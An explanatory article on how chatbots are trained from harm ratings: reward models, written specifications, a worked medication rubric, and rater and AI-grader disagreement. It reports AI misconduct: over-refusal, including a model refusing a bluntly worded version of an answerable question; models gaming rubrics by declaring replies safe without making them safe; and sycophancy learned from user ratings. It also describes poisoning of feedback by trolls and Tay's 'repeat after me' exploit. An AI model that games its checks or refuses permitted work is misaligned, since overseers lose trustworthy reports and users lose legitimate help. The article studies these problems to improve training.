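# Training chatbots on signals of bad outcomes, and protecting those signals from manipulation

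## What a bad-outcome signal is and how a chatbot learns from it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and knowledge but no particular way of replying. They then train it on examples of good replies. Finally, people or other programs rate the model's own replies, and the developers adjust the model to produce replies like the well-rated ones more often. A bad-outcome signal is any label, score or rating in this last stage that marks a reply as harmful or as having led to harm.

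A bad-outcome signal can fail because it measures something other than harm or because the people who supply it are lying. To understand either failure, it helps to know what the signal refers to and how it reaches the model.

### Three meanings of "bad outcome"

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help tracking down a former partner who has moved away, the chatbot writes a plan, and the person carries it out. "Bad outcome" could refer to the harmful request, the harmful reply, or the harm that followed. A rater can read the request and the reply in the transcript, but the harm that followed is rarely recorded there.

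The harmfulness of a prompt is a poor guide to the harmfulness of the reply. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) asked trained annotators to write 1,250 prompts, sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off, and had annotators rate the severity of prompt and reply separately. The reply was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of the pairs, equally harmful in 36% (mostly harmless prompts with harmless replies) and more harmful in 3%. In 32 of the 40 pairs where the reply was more harmful, the annotators had rated the prompt entirely safe. A reviewer who looked at replies only when the prompt seemed harmful would miss those 32 of the 141 harmful replies, and 87% of the replies they did review would be harmless. The 32 were mostly mild, and none reached the top of the severity scale. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity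 level, so the percentages are no guide to ordinary traffic.

OpenAI had already shifted the focus of its training from the user's request towards the model's reply. Its earlier models learned to comply with requests classed as safe and refuse the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a failure of this approach, in which the company's o3 model gave a full technical answer to a neutrally worded question but flatly refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe-completions", where the penalty depends on what the reply contains. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should still decline when a user announces an intention to hurt someone, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

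Harm in the world is presumably what everyone cares about, but a transcript usually ends before the harm starts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations, and they could count a case only when the conversation contained some trace of what had happened afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found a user who had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers think both figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets a chatbot's advice has little reason to come back and tell the chatbot. Most of the users who had acted on a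 distorted belief still held it, so a complaint button would not have caught those cases either.

Raters face the same gap, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated shop. Two hundred participants questioned a small chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. The buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate judgments. Its average rating fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65, and the regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%. The other half used a version trained on judgments made after a simulated outcome. Its average rating hardly changed (3.69, then 3.71), and the regret rate was 23%.

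A shop is an easy case, though, because the outcome is a single fact that the experimenter can reveal a minute later. Nobody can do that for advice about a marriage or a diagnosis. So in practice, a bad-outcome signal is nearly always a judgment of a reply, based on the harm the judge imagines it would cause.

### From a judgment to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The developers give the model a prompt and have it write several responses. They rate the responses using a set of reward signals (is the answer correct, is it safe, do users like it), then update the model to make it more likely to produce the higher-rated responses and less likely to produce the lower-rated ones. They repeat this with more prompts. When the ratings are ultimately based on human judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning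 from human feedback, or RLHF.

The training loop needs far more ratings than people can give. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at Meta of about 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, or more than a million examples in one to two days. For every prompt, the system sampled four replies and used the best-scoring one to update the model. Because people can't rate replies at that rate, they judge a limited set beforehand, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then rates the replies during training.

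Meta used three reward models in its main runs. One scored helpfulness, one penalized unsafe replies, and one estimated the chance that a user would react with a heart. The developers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and added a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with. The penalty for a harmful reply, relative to an unhelpful one, therefore depends partly on weights the developers choose.

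In this arrangement, the chatbot is trained only on scores that the reward model extrapolates from the raters' judgments. This makes the method workable because a few thousand judgments can steer replies to prompts no rater has seen. However, a wrong judgment also affects the scores of similar replies. If raters mark a careful answer about medication as harmful, the reward model may lower its score for careful answers about medication in general.

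Judgments often come as preference pairs: two replies to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better or, in safety work, which is less harmful. The usual way of turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Meta used it for its helpfulness reward model. If the reward model gives reply A the score $r_A$ and reply B the score $r_B$, the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

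$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Training runs this backwards: it starts from the choices that raters made and adjusts the scores until the formula assigns those choices a high probability.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The scores from a reward model trained only on pairs therefore show which of two replies is worse, but they include no fixed cutoff below which a reply is unacceptable.

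The size of each adjustment depends on how surprising the label is. If the gap is 1 in favour of A, a label that also favours A widens it with a force proportional to 0.27, the probability the formula gave to B. A label that favours B narrows it with a force proportional to 0.73, nearly three times as much. The larger adjustment is sensible if the surprising label is an honest correction, but an equally surprising false label has the same effect.

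Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs and the same formula, but it scores a reply by how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it, compared with a frozen copy from before the training. Widening the gap between the two scores therefore means changing the chatbot directly. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single replies marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it doesn't need pairs. Both methods are simpler to run than the full loop, but they leave developers without a separate scoring model to test before the labels affect the chatbot.

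### Who supplies the signal

The standard source is paid raters, who read a transcript and record a verdict according to written guidelines. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, note that this is expensive and that the pool of suitable workers is limited. Careful labeling is slow even on a small scale. For the 1,250 pairs described above, two annotators independently labeled 571, two other reviewers helped settle the disagreements, and one annotator then labeled the rest. Paid raters also see only what the developers decide to show them. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, a report on a research chatbot that Meta opened to the American public, note that the instructions shape the data, which is unlikely to keep up with what the public wants.

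Experts cost more per judgment but can catch errors that a general rater would miss, such as a drug dose that is wrong by a factor of ten. Developers tend to save them for difficult categories. Judgments from vetted raters of either kind are called trusted labels when developers use them to train or check a cheaper source of judgments.

An AI grader is a language model that applies a written policy or a rubric (a list of criteria) in place of a person, which makes it practical to grade many replies. When OpenAI tested safe-completions, a model graded four replies to each of about 9,000 prompts for every chatbot under comparison. The grader has only the text and the policy to work from, and it can do much worse on replies than on prompts. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a GPT-5 grader found 92% of the harmful labels that annotators had given to prompts but only 48% of those they had given to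 replies, and fewer than one in four of its flags on replies was correct. Harmful replies were rare in that collection, which lowers the last figure. Still, many of the errors came from educational explanations or from alarming words in a harmless context, both of which are common in real chatbot replies.

An automatic classifier, a smaller model built for one fixed question, is cheaper still, at almost nothing per message. BlenderBot 3 used a classifier that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, along with a list of suspect keywords, to check the user's messages and its own draft replies before showing them. A classifier recognizes messages that resemble the examples its developers collected, so it may miss new kinds of harm.

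Ordinary users give feedback for free, and they know what they wanted. Unlike the other sources on this list, they sometimes also know what happened afterward. But few of them give feedback, and only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. Users also seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one, and Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores as a result. BlenderBot 3 asked anyone who pressed thumbs-down to pick a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate", which makes a vague dislike somewhat more like a report of harm. Major products have also been trained on user ratings, including the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to withdraw three days later.

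Anyone can be a user, of course, including people who would enjoy seeing the chatbot misbehave.

### Tay, and two kinds of abuse

Microsoft introduced an experimental chatbot named Tay on 23 March 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay had the persona of a young American woman and talked to the public on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

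On the Thursday, a Microsoft spokesperson gave the trade publication eWeek the company's first explanation, "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On the Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that users tricked the bot by tweeting "repeat after me" at it, after which it repeated whatever came next.

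The common account that the internet taught the chatbot Tay to be racist may be only partly right. Tay repeated some offensive sentences on command, which requires no learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that it then began producing offensive posts of its own. Training on abusive messages could explain those posts, but Tay could also have been merely continuing in the tone of the conversation.

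A manipulative user gives a chatbot false ratings on purpose to change what it learns. Once the developers train on those ratings, the model changes for everybody. This difference matters for any defence, because a user who merely coaxes a vile reply out of a chatbot may embarrass the company but doesn't change the model other users get. Ju and colleagues call manipulative users "trolls" and users who rate in good faith "helpers". Poisoning is the broader term for planting false or misleading examples in training data.

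The two kinds of abuse need not come from the same people. A filter for offensive language would discard data from someone who swears at a chatbot but correctly reports its worst replies, even though those labels are good and perhaps unusually valuable. It would also keep data from someone who is never rude but marks every harmful reply as excellent.

Developers can at least delay a rating's effect on the chatbot. Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 on large batches of its users' conversations and ratings, and never to update it live. They mention Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, and they intended to filter the data before each retraining. A crowd cannot train such a chatbot to misbehave within a day, but false ratings that survive the filter still go into the next batch, and every user then gets the model trained on it.

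## Writing down what counts as harm

A rating can be called false only if there is a standard to check it against. If developers only ask raters to mark harmful replies, one rater may mark an explanation of lock-picking while another does not, and both have followed the instructions. Developers therefore write a specification, a document that defines what raters and AI graders should count as harm.

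*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's commentary on its published specification, gives a useful test for any rule. One person should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt, and a second person should be able to tell whether that answer breaks the rule. "Be helpful and safe" fails this test, and smarter raters would not fix the problem. OpenAI argues that people have to trade one value against another in hard cases, and that intelligence alone isn't enough to decide which trade to make. So whoever writes a specification has to decide what raters look at, how much the user's situation counts, how finely to grade the harm, and how much harm is too much.

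### The request or the reply

In 2025 OpenAI switched from judging requests to judging replies because of problems with dual-use questions, whose answers can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. For example, Yuan and colleagues asked o3 a neutrally worded question about the wiring and battery needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. A fireworks technician and a bomb-maker could both send the same question, and a rater deciding whether the model should refuse it can only guess which of them is asking. Policy writers had to choose between refusing whole subjects, such as virology, and accepting that some dangerous detail would get out.

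Judging the reply lets them answer part of the question. For illicit behaviour, the test is now whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". Step-by-step procedures, troubleshooting and sensitive data can all count. The model may describe in broad terms how car thieves usually work, but not coach someone through a theft. When asked about the pyrotechnic charge, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, referred the user to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank.

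A rater applying this test judges whether the reply gives the user something that makes hurting someone easier, and doesn't have to predict whether anyone will get hurt. By similar reasoning, the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allows the model to translate or summarize dangerous text that a user has pasted in, as long as the model adds nothing to it. The user already has the text, so translating it adds little risk.

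To find out whether the switch helped, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned to be as helpful as the policy allowed. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy then compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. They rated 90% of the second model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The gain in helpfulness was larger, with the second model rated more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. When OpenAI's automatic graders scored replies to a larger set of prompts, the safety gain was clearest on dual-use questions, where one would expect it, and the second model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help.

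OpenAI changed its Model Spec to match. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some categories of instruction called for "refusal or extra caution", and by October it had changed the phrase to "refusal or safe completion".

### What users say about themselves

Even when raters are judging the reply, they need to see the request. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should answer. If the user asks for help building the bomb, and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosive, the model should refuse, even though the number is the same. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Facilitation matters little here, since anyone can look up the volume of a sphere. A rater who saw only the reply "4.19 cubic metres" couldn't tell whether to label it harmful.

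Stating a good intention changes the model's response much less than stating a bad one. The model may not give anyone a precise recipe for methamphetamine, even for a historical or educational purpose. Nor may it tailor political persuasion to a user who describes himself and asks it to change his mind about a candidate. It gives him general arguments instead, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This asymmetry is sensible because people have little reason to pose as bombers but can easily pose as chemistry teachers. OpenAI also tells the model never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, presumably because a user who means harm would lie.

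Context can also change whether a reply counts as harmful when the user states no intention. In one Model Spec example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. Directing this user to a hardware store is a violation, though the same reply to a sailor would be fine. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, so a rater may also need to know the user's age before labeling the reply. A specification has to list the facts raters should use, or each rater will pick their own.

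### Grades and cutoffs

The simplest label is yes or no. It is quick to apply and gives raters only one boundary to disagree about, but it puts a tactless joke in the same class as a recipe for nerve gas. Yuan and colleagues used yes/no labels for policy violations and then graded the harmfulness of replies on a separate four-level scale. On prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies fell in the top two levels, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Counting unsafe replies would not have revealed this difference. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so the change in safety training may not explain the whole gap.

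A scale has more boundaries to define, though. In the paper's summary of its scale, a reply is "negligible" if the worst case is mild *or* harm is extremely unlikely, and "high" if the worst case is severe *or* serious harm is likely. A reply that could kill someone, but almost certainly won't, meets both definitions. The full instructions to the grader may resolve this, but if they don't, two careful graders could put the same reply at opposite ends of the scale.

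Another option is to break the judgment into small yes/no checks. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents, models that act through software tools as well as writing replies. It sorted the checks under four headings: which tools the agent used, what it passed to them, what it told the user, and whether it was helpful. A program could settle every check except whether the agent had refused. Failing certain checks brought a penalty for the whole heading, however well the agent did on the others. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, training on these checks cut the average risk score over four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%. A coarser reward, based on refusals and on whether the agent used only safe tools, cut it to 24.2%. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the two methods ended with similar scores (24.8% for the checks and 26.4% for the coarser reward).

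Checklists may be less useful for chatbots than for agents. A reader can tell from a log whether an agent called a particular tool, but not whether a piece of advice was dangerous. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, consider checklists easy to add up but coarse, and free-text critiques expressive but hard to turn into a number. Rating scales that describe each level in writing fall somewhere in between.

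A graded scale still needs a cutoff, the level at which a reply counts as a bad outcome. If the cutoff is too high, harmful replies go unpenalized. If it is too low, the model learns to refuse requests it could have answered safely, which is called over-refusal.

### Rules, categories and principles

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues gave Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot, 23 short rules and asked raters about one rule at a time. Raters are more likely to agree on whether a chatbot claimed to be human than on whether it was harmful. But a short rule can be too broad. Sparrow was not supposed to answer medical questions at all, although it could encourage the user to see a doctor.

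MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, starts from categories instead. Its AILuminate benchmark covers twelve hazards, including violent crime, hate, privacy and specialized advice. Shared categories make it possible to compare chatbots from different companies, and developers can use them to check for harms they might have left out. But a rater can't tell from a heading like "specialized advice" which medical replies are harmful, so MLCommons also needs a written standard for each category.

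The Model Spec has combined general aims with specific rules since its first version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. The October 2025 version has three tiers of content. The model must never produce prohibited content, which includes only sexual content involving minors. It may handle restricted content, such as weapons instructions, only by transforming text that the user supplied. It may produce sensitive content, such as gore, in appropriate contexts such as medicine or history. Many rules come with sample prompts, each with one reply that complies and one that doesn't. These pairs probably improve agreement between raters more than the rules do, because they show what separates an acceptable reply from an unacceptable one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes made on 18 August 2026, which concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account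 of its own limits. They list no change to the three tiers.

Developers must choose how finely to divide the rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the first version, objected that a single rule on hazardous information covered both weapons of mass destruction and self-harm, although a rule for one needs to be much harder to get around than a rule for the other. By October 2025, the Model Spec had a separate rule on self-harm.

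Anthropic went furthest towards principles in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The document absolutely prohibits a handful of things, including help with weapons capable of mass casualties. For nearly everything else, Anthropic explains its reasons and asks the model to weigh factors such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, and how much difference the model's help would make. Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the reply that would be best across the whole group. This is a good way to handle dual-use questions, but two raters may imagine different groups.

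The differences become concrete when a user asks about coming off a prescribed medicine:

| Specification | Main form | What it implies for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's rules | Short list of prohibitions | Don't answer; suggest a doctor |
| MLCommons hazards | Categories, each with a standard | Check it under "specialized advice" |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Tiers, rules and sample replies | Give information and a brief disclaimer, but no definitive advice |
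| Anthropic's constitution | Principles with reasons | Weigh the risk of injury against the value of a frank answer |

### An example: stopping prescribed medication

None of these is detailed enough for a rater judging replies about medication. A developer could write something more specific, like the illustration below, but clinicians would have to review a real version.

> Grade the reply, not the question. If the reply advises stopping or reducing a prescribed medicine without first consulting the prescriber, grade it by the worst recognized result of following that advice: 1 for discomfort that passes without treatment, 2 for illness or injury that needs treatment, 3 for death or lasting injury. Give every other reply 0. Grades 2 and 3 count as harmful.

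"Recognized" means that a standard drug reference lists the result, which keeps raters from arguing about freak events.

Three cases are clear. A user has taken alprazolam, a sedative, every day for a year, and the chatbot tells them to throw the rest away tonight. Sudden withdrawal can cause fatal seizures, so the reply gets a 3. Another user is tired of a steroid nasal spray for hay fever, and the chatbot says to stop whenever they like. The sneezing may come back, so the reply gets a 1. A third asks what it feels like to come off sertraline, an antidepressant. The reply gets a 0 because it describes dizziness and poor sleep, explains that people usually reduce the dose gradually, and suggests making a plan with the prescriber.

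Now suppose a user who has just started penicillin has swelling lips and trouble breathing, and asks whether to take the next tablet. The chatbot tells them not to take it and to call an ambulance immediately. One rater applies the specification literally and gives this reply a 2, because it advises stopping a medicine without consulting the prescriber and an untreated infection can become serious. Another sees that the reply may save the user's life and gives it a 0. Worse, anyone who follows the text would give a 0 to the reply "keep taking it until you've spoken to your doctor".

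OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar tension. Under one rule, the model should try to prevent imminent harm but also avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong. In the penicillin case, a cautious rater could cite that rule against either reply.

The other borderline case is a user who has taken diazepam daily for years and is going to stop today, whatever the doctor thinks. The chatbot warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. It explains that doctors lower the dose in small steps over weeks or months, urges the user to keep taking the usual dose until they have seen a pharmacist or another doctor, and lists symptoms that need emergency care. One rater gives the reply a 3 because it explains how to come off diazepam without the prescriber. Another compares it with what the user was about to do and gives it a 0. Both raters also give a 0 to "I can't help with that",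 even though the user who gets that reply stops today.

The first draft fails both times because it has no baseline. Raters are grading the advice without asking what would happen to this person otherwise. It also treats saying nothing as harmless. A revision could read:

> Grade the reply by the worst recognized result if the user follows it and otherwise does what they have said they will do. General information about how people come off a medicine is acceptable. A dose-by-dose schedule for this user is acceptable only if their clinician set it. Grade any other such schedule by the worst recognized result of coming off that medicine too fast. Grades 2 and 3 count as harmful.

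The developer then regrades every case, including the clear ones, in case the revision has broken something that used to work:

| Reply | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Alprazolam: "throw the rest away" | 3 | 3 |
| Nasal spray: "stop whenever you like" | 1 | 1 |
| Sertraline: information and a plan with the prescriber | 0 | 0 |
| Penicillin: "don't take it, call an ambulance" | 2 or 0 | 0 |
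| Penicillin: "keep taking it until you've spoken to your doctor" | 0 | 3 |
| Diazepam: warning and general information | 3 or 0 | 0 |
| Diazepam: "I can't help with that" | 0 | 3 |

The ban on personal schedules guards against errors that neither the chatbot nor the user would detect, since the chatbot rarely has information about the user's other medicines or history of seizures. It also keeps people from learning to get a schedule by typing "I'm stopping anyway."

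The last row is the most debatable. A developer might reasonably think that failing to warn someone is less bad than giving them dangerous advice, and cap the grade for omissions at 2. Medical knowledge can't determine whether that is the right choice. The revision also has gaps. For example, raters now need to know whether someone who says "I'm done with these pills" has a plan or is just in a bad mood.

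### The case against rules, and the case against principles

Critics of written rules would expect this, because however often a rule is revised, cases its author didn't foresee will keep arising. They can add that a model in training finds the gaps faster than raters do. Shan and Shao describe models that satisfy the wording of a criterion but miss its point, for example by announcing that a reply is safe without making it safe. The medical equivalent is adding "consult your doctor" to dangerous advice. OpenAI tries to prevent this in the Model Spec with an example of a violation, in which the reply disowns a terrorist group but still supplies its recruitment pamphlet.

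Anthropic's constitution has a subtler version of the complaint. Anthropic worries that a model that learns to recommend professional help even when that doesn't serve the person may also learn, more broadly, to put covering itself ahead of meeting the user's needs. On this view, a narrow rule can cause harm well beyond the cases it was written for.

Defenders of rules reply that people can at least see a gap in a rule and close it. OpenAI compares this to courts building up case law around a constitution that could not have anticipated every dispute. The company also tests its models against the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents test scenarios for this and describes the Model Spec as a living document that changes partly because OpenAI keeps finding cases it needs to cover. Defenders of rules also object that broad principles hide disagreement. Two raters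 can both endorse "avoid harm", apply it in opposite ways and never find out. And if the whole specification is "be helpful and safe", outsiders have nothing specific to object to, so in practice the interpretation is left to the model.

Supporters of principles can answer that inconsistency comes from guidance that lacks detail, and that adding reasons and worked examples reduces it without requiring a rule for every case. They can also accept rigid rules where a single mistake would be catastrophic, as Anthropic does.

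Specific rules seem better than principles for labeling, because if each rater uses a private definition of harm, the reward model learns a blend that nobody chose. But people need principles to notice when a rule is wrong. The first draft of the medication rule gave the wrong result for the penicillin reply, and people could see the mistake only because they knew what the rule was for.

The two approaches also overlap. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. The constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric may apply to only one. A developer can start from principles and derive a checklist for each prompt. Loye and colleagues automated a version of this by having GPT-5.1 write the checks for each task from a template. The raters or graders then have a concrete list to follow, but the person or model that writes the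 list has to make the hard judgments. OpenAI has many rules but doesn't expect them to capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

### Who decides

Even a perfectly written rule would leave some disagreements about what counts as harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and treats a reply that begins by raising ethical questions as a violation, because it values intellectual freedom and doesn't want the model to judge the user. A public-health doctor might apply the rule exactly as OpenAI does and still reasonably think that the plan itself is the harmful reply.

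In another pair of examples, OpenAI's Model Spec has the model refuse to write a roommate advertisement with the words "no white people" but agree to write one with "no parents". Both advertisements exclude a group, and whether the model writes them depends on which traits OpenAI treats as protected.

At present the developer decides what counts as harm. At OpenAI, anyone can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and representatives of several departments approve the final text. Public opinion has some influence. After the first version, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and OpenAI responded that it was exploring ways to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the company's early studies of public views had led to some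 changes, though the participants were not yet representative.

Finding a representative group is hard. Yuan and colleagues withheld OpenAI's policy from their outside reviewers so that the ratings would reflect how the general public sees safety. But they recruited people with a strong record in knowledge work, who may not see safety as the general public does. Shan and Shao point out that a criterion written for English replies may also not carry over to Japanese or Korean, where being respectful depends on forms of address that vary with the relationship between the speakers. They also warn that once a value judgment is in a rubric, people tend to treat it as an objective standard. They propose involving more of the affected people in writing the criteria and giving them a formal way to contest the result.

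Until that happens, the public will keep applying its own answer instead of the one a company's raters use. For example, a user who gives the tobacco plan a thumbs-down because smoking kills people is rating it honestly, but the rating contradicts the specification.

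## Checking that the labels measure harm

Raters who have read the same specification still disagree, and sometimes they agree on the wrong label. Before training on labels, developers need to know how often they are wrong and in which direction. Random errors mostly weaken the signal, but errors that tend in the same direction do more damage because the chatbot can learn them.

### Raters disagree about what is unsafe

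Most labeling projects have three to five people judge each item, which is too few to tell a careless rater from a real split in opinion. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic backgrounds all rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" was enough to count the reply as unsafe. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 judged the reply safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

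Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of only 0.20 for DICES. If raters called a third of replies unsafe and were never unsure, two people labeling at random at that rate would disagree 44% of the time. With an alpha of 0.20, real raters would disagree 80% as often, or about 36% of the time.

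Demographic differences explain some of this, but less than one might expect. *GRASP* (2023) compares agreement within groups of DICES raters to their agreement with everyone else:

| Raters | Number | Alpha within the group | Alpha with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
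| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 |

White men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". White women and Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with each other. But these groups are tiny, and only two of the DICES results in this analysis survived a correction for making many comparisons. Even the most cohesive group has an alpha of only 0.24, so people of the same background disagree nearly as much as people of different backgrounds. Recruiting a balanced panel makes the labels more representative, but it won't make the raters agree. (Alpha may also exaggerate the problem. Other measures in the same analysis show more agreement, possibly because alpha overcorrects when one label is much more common than the other.)

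Balancing a panel of raters is also difficult. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) estimates that women report more safety risks than men among White and South Asian raters, but fewer among other Asian raters. A panel with the right number of women and the right number of Asian raters could therefore still be biased toward reporting more or fewer risks.

Trust and safety specialists also labeled the DICES conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues found that the experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. The experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may be applying rules that the crowd didn't know. But a developer who trained on the crowd's labels would be using a much more permissive standard than the company's own.

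How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. If raters have misunderstood the task, they need better training. If the specification is ambiguous, someone should rewrite it. If raters have different values, someone has to decide whose view the label should reflect. Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people are often mistaken about why they made a decision, so the researchers inferred the reasons from the labels. For each DICES rater, they fitted a short list of rules that reproduced the rater's verdicts as closely as possible. A rule might class a reply as unsafe if the user had made a false claim and the chatbot had changed the subject. They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels.

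Some raters apparently marked conversations unsafe because the user was offensive, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover either case. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

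Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate, because clarifying whether changing the subject is good enough requires a value judgment. They also seem to have kept the 19 raters whom Aroyo's team dropped, so some of the misunderstandings may come from careless raters.

When raters disagree, the usual practice is to take the majority label. This works well when the disagreement comes from occasional mistakes. If three raters each have a 90% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 97% of the time. It works badly when opinion is divided. Suppose 40% of people would call a reply unsafe. A panel of three will label it unsafe 35% of the time and a panel of five 32% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. A panel of a hundred would nearly always label it safe, but that label would no longer distinguish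 the reply from one that everybody considers harmless.

A majority label discards information whenever the minority has a consistent reason for its view. This was common in DICES. For most demographic groups, Oesterling's team found rules that picked out replies the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. They suggest adding those rules to the majority's. However, these rules can only make the standard stricter, and a chatbot that had to satisfy every group would probably refuse too much. It seems better to keep the vote counts. A reply that 95% of raters call unsafe can then get a larger penalty than one that 60% call unsafe, and the specification's writers can review the close votes.

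### AI graders make their own mistakes

An AI grader can apply the same interpretation of the specification to every reply, which removes most of the variation between raters, but that interpretation may be wrong. For example, the GPT-5 grader that Hu and colleagues tested missed about half of the "harmful" labels that people had given to replies.

Omar and colleagues propose a test of whether a grader can stand in for a person. They take three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the grader's label, and calculate alpha again. The grader passes if they can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. They tried 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with whichever prompt suited each grader best.

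Four of the eleven graders passed on DICES with their best prompts, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. But a grader can match the average rater and still match some groups poorly, so the researchers also ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, passed in all of them. The other three narrowly failed among Latine raters. No grader passed with the standard prompt on a dataset about the severity of hate speech.

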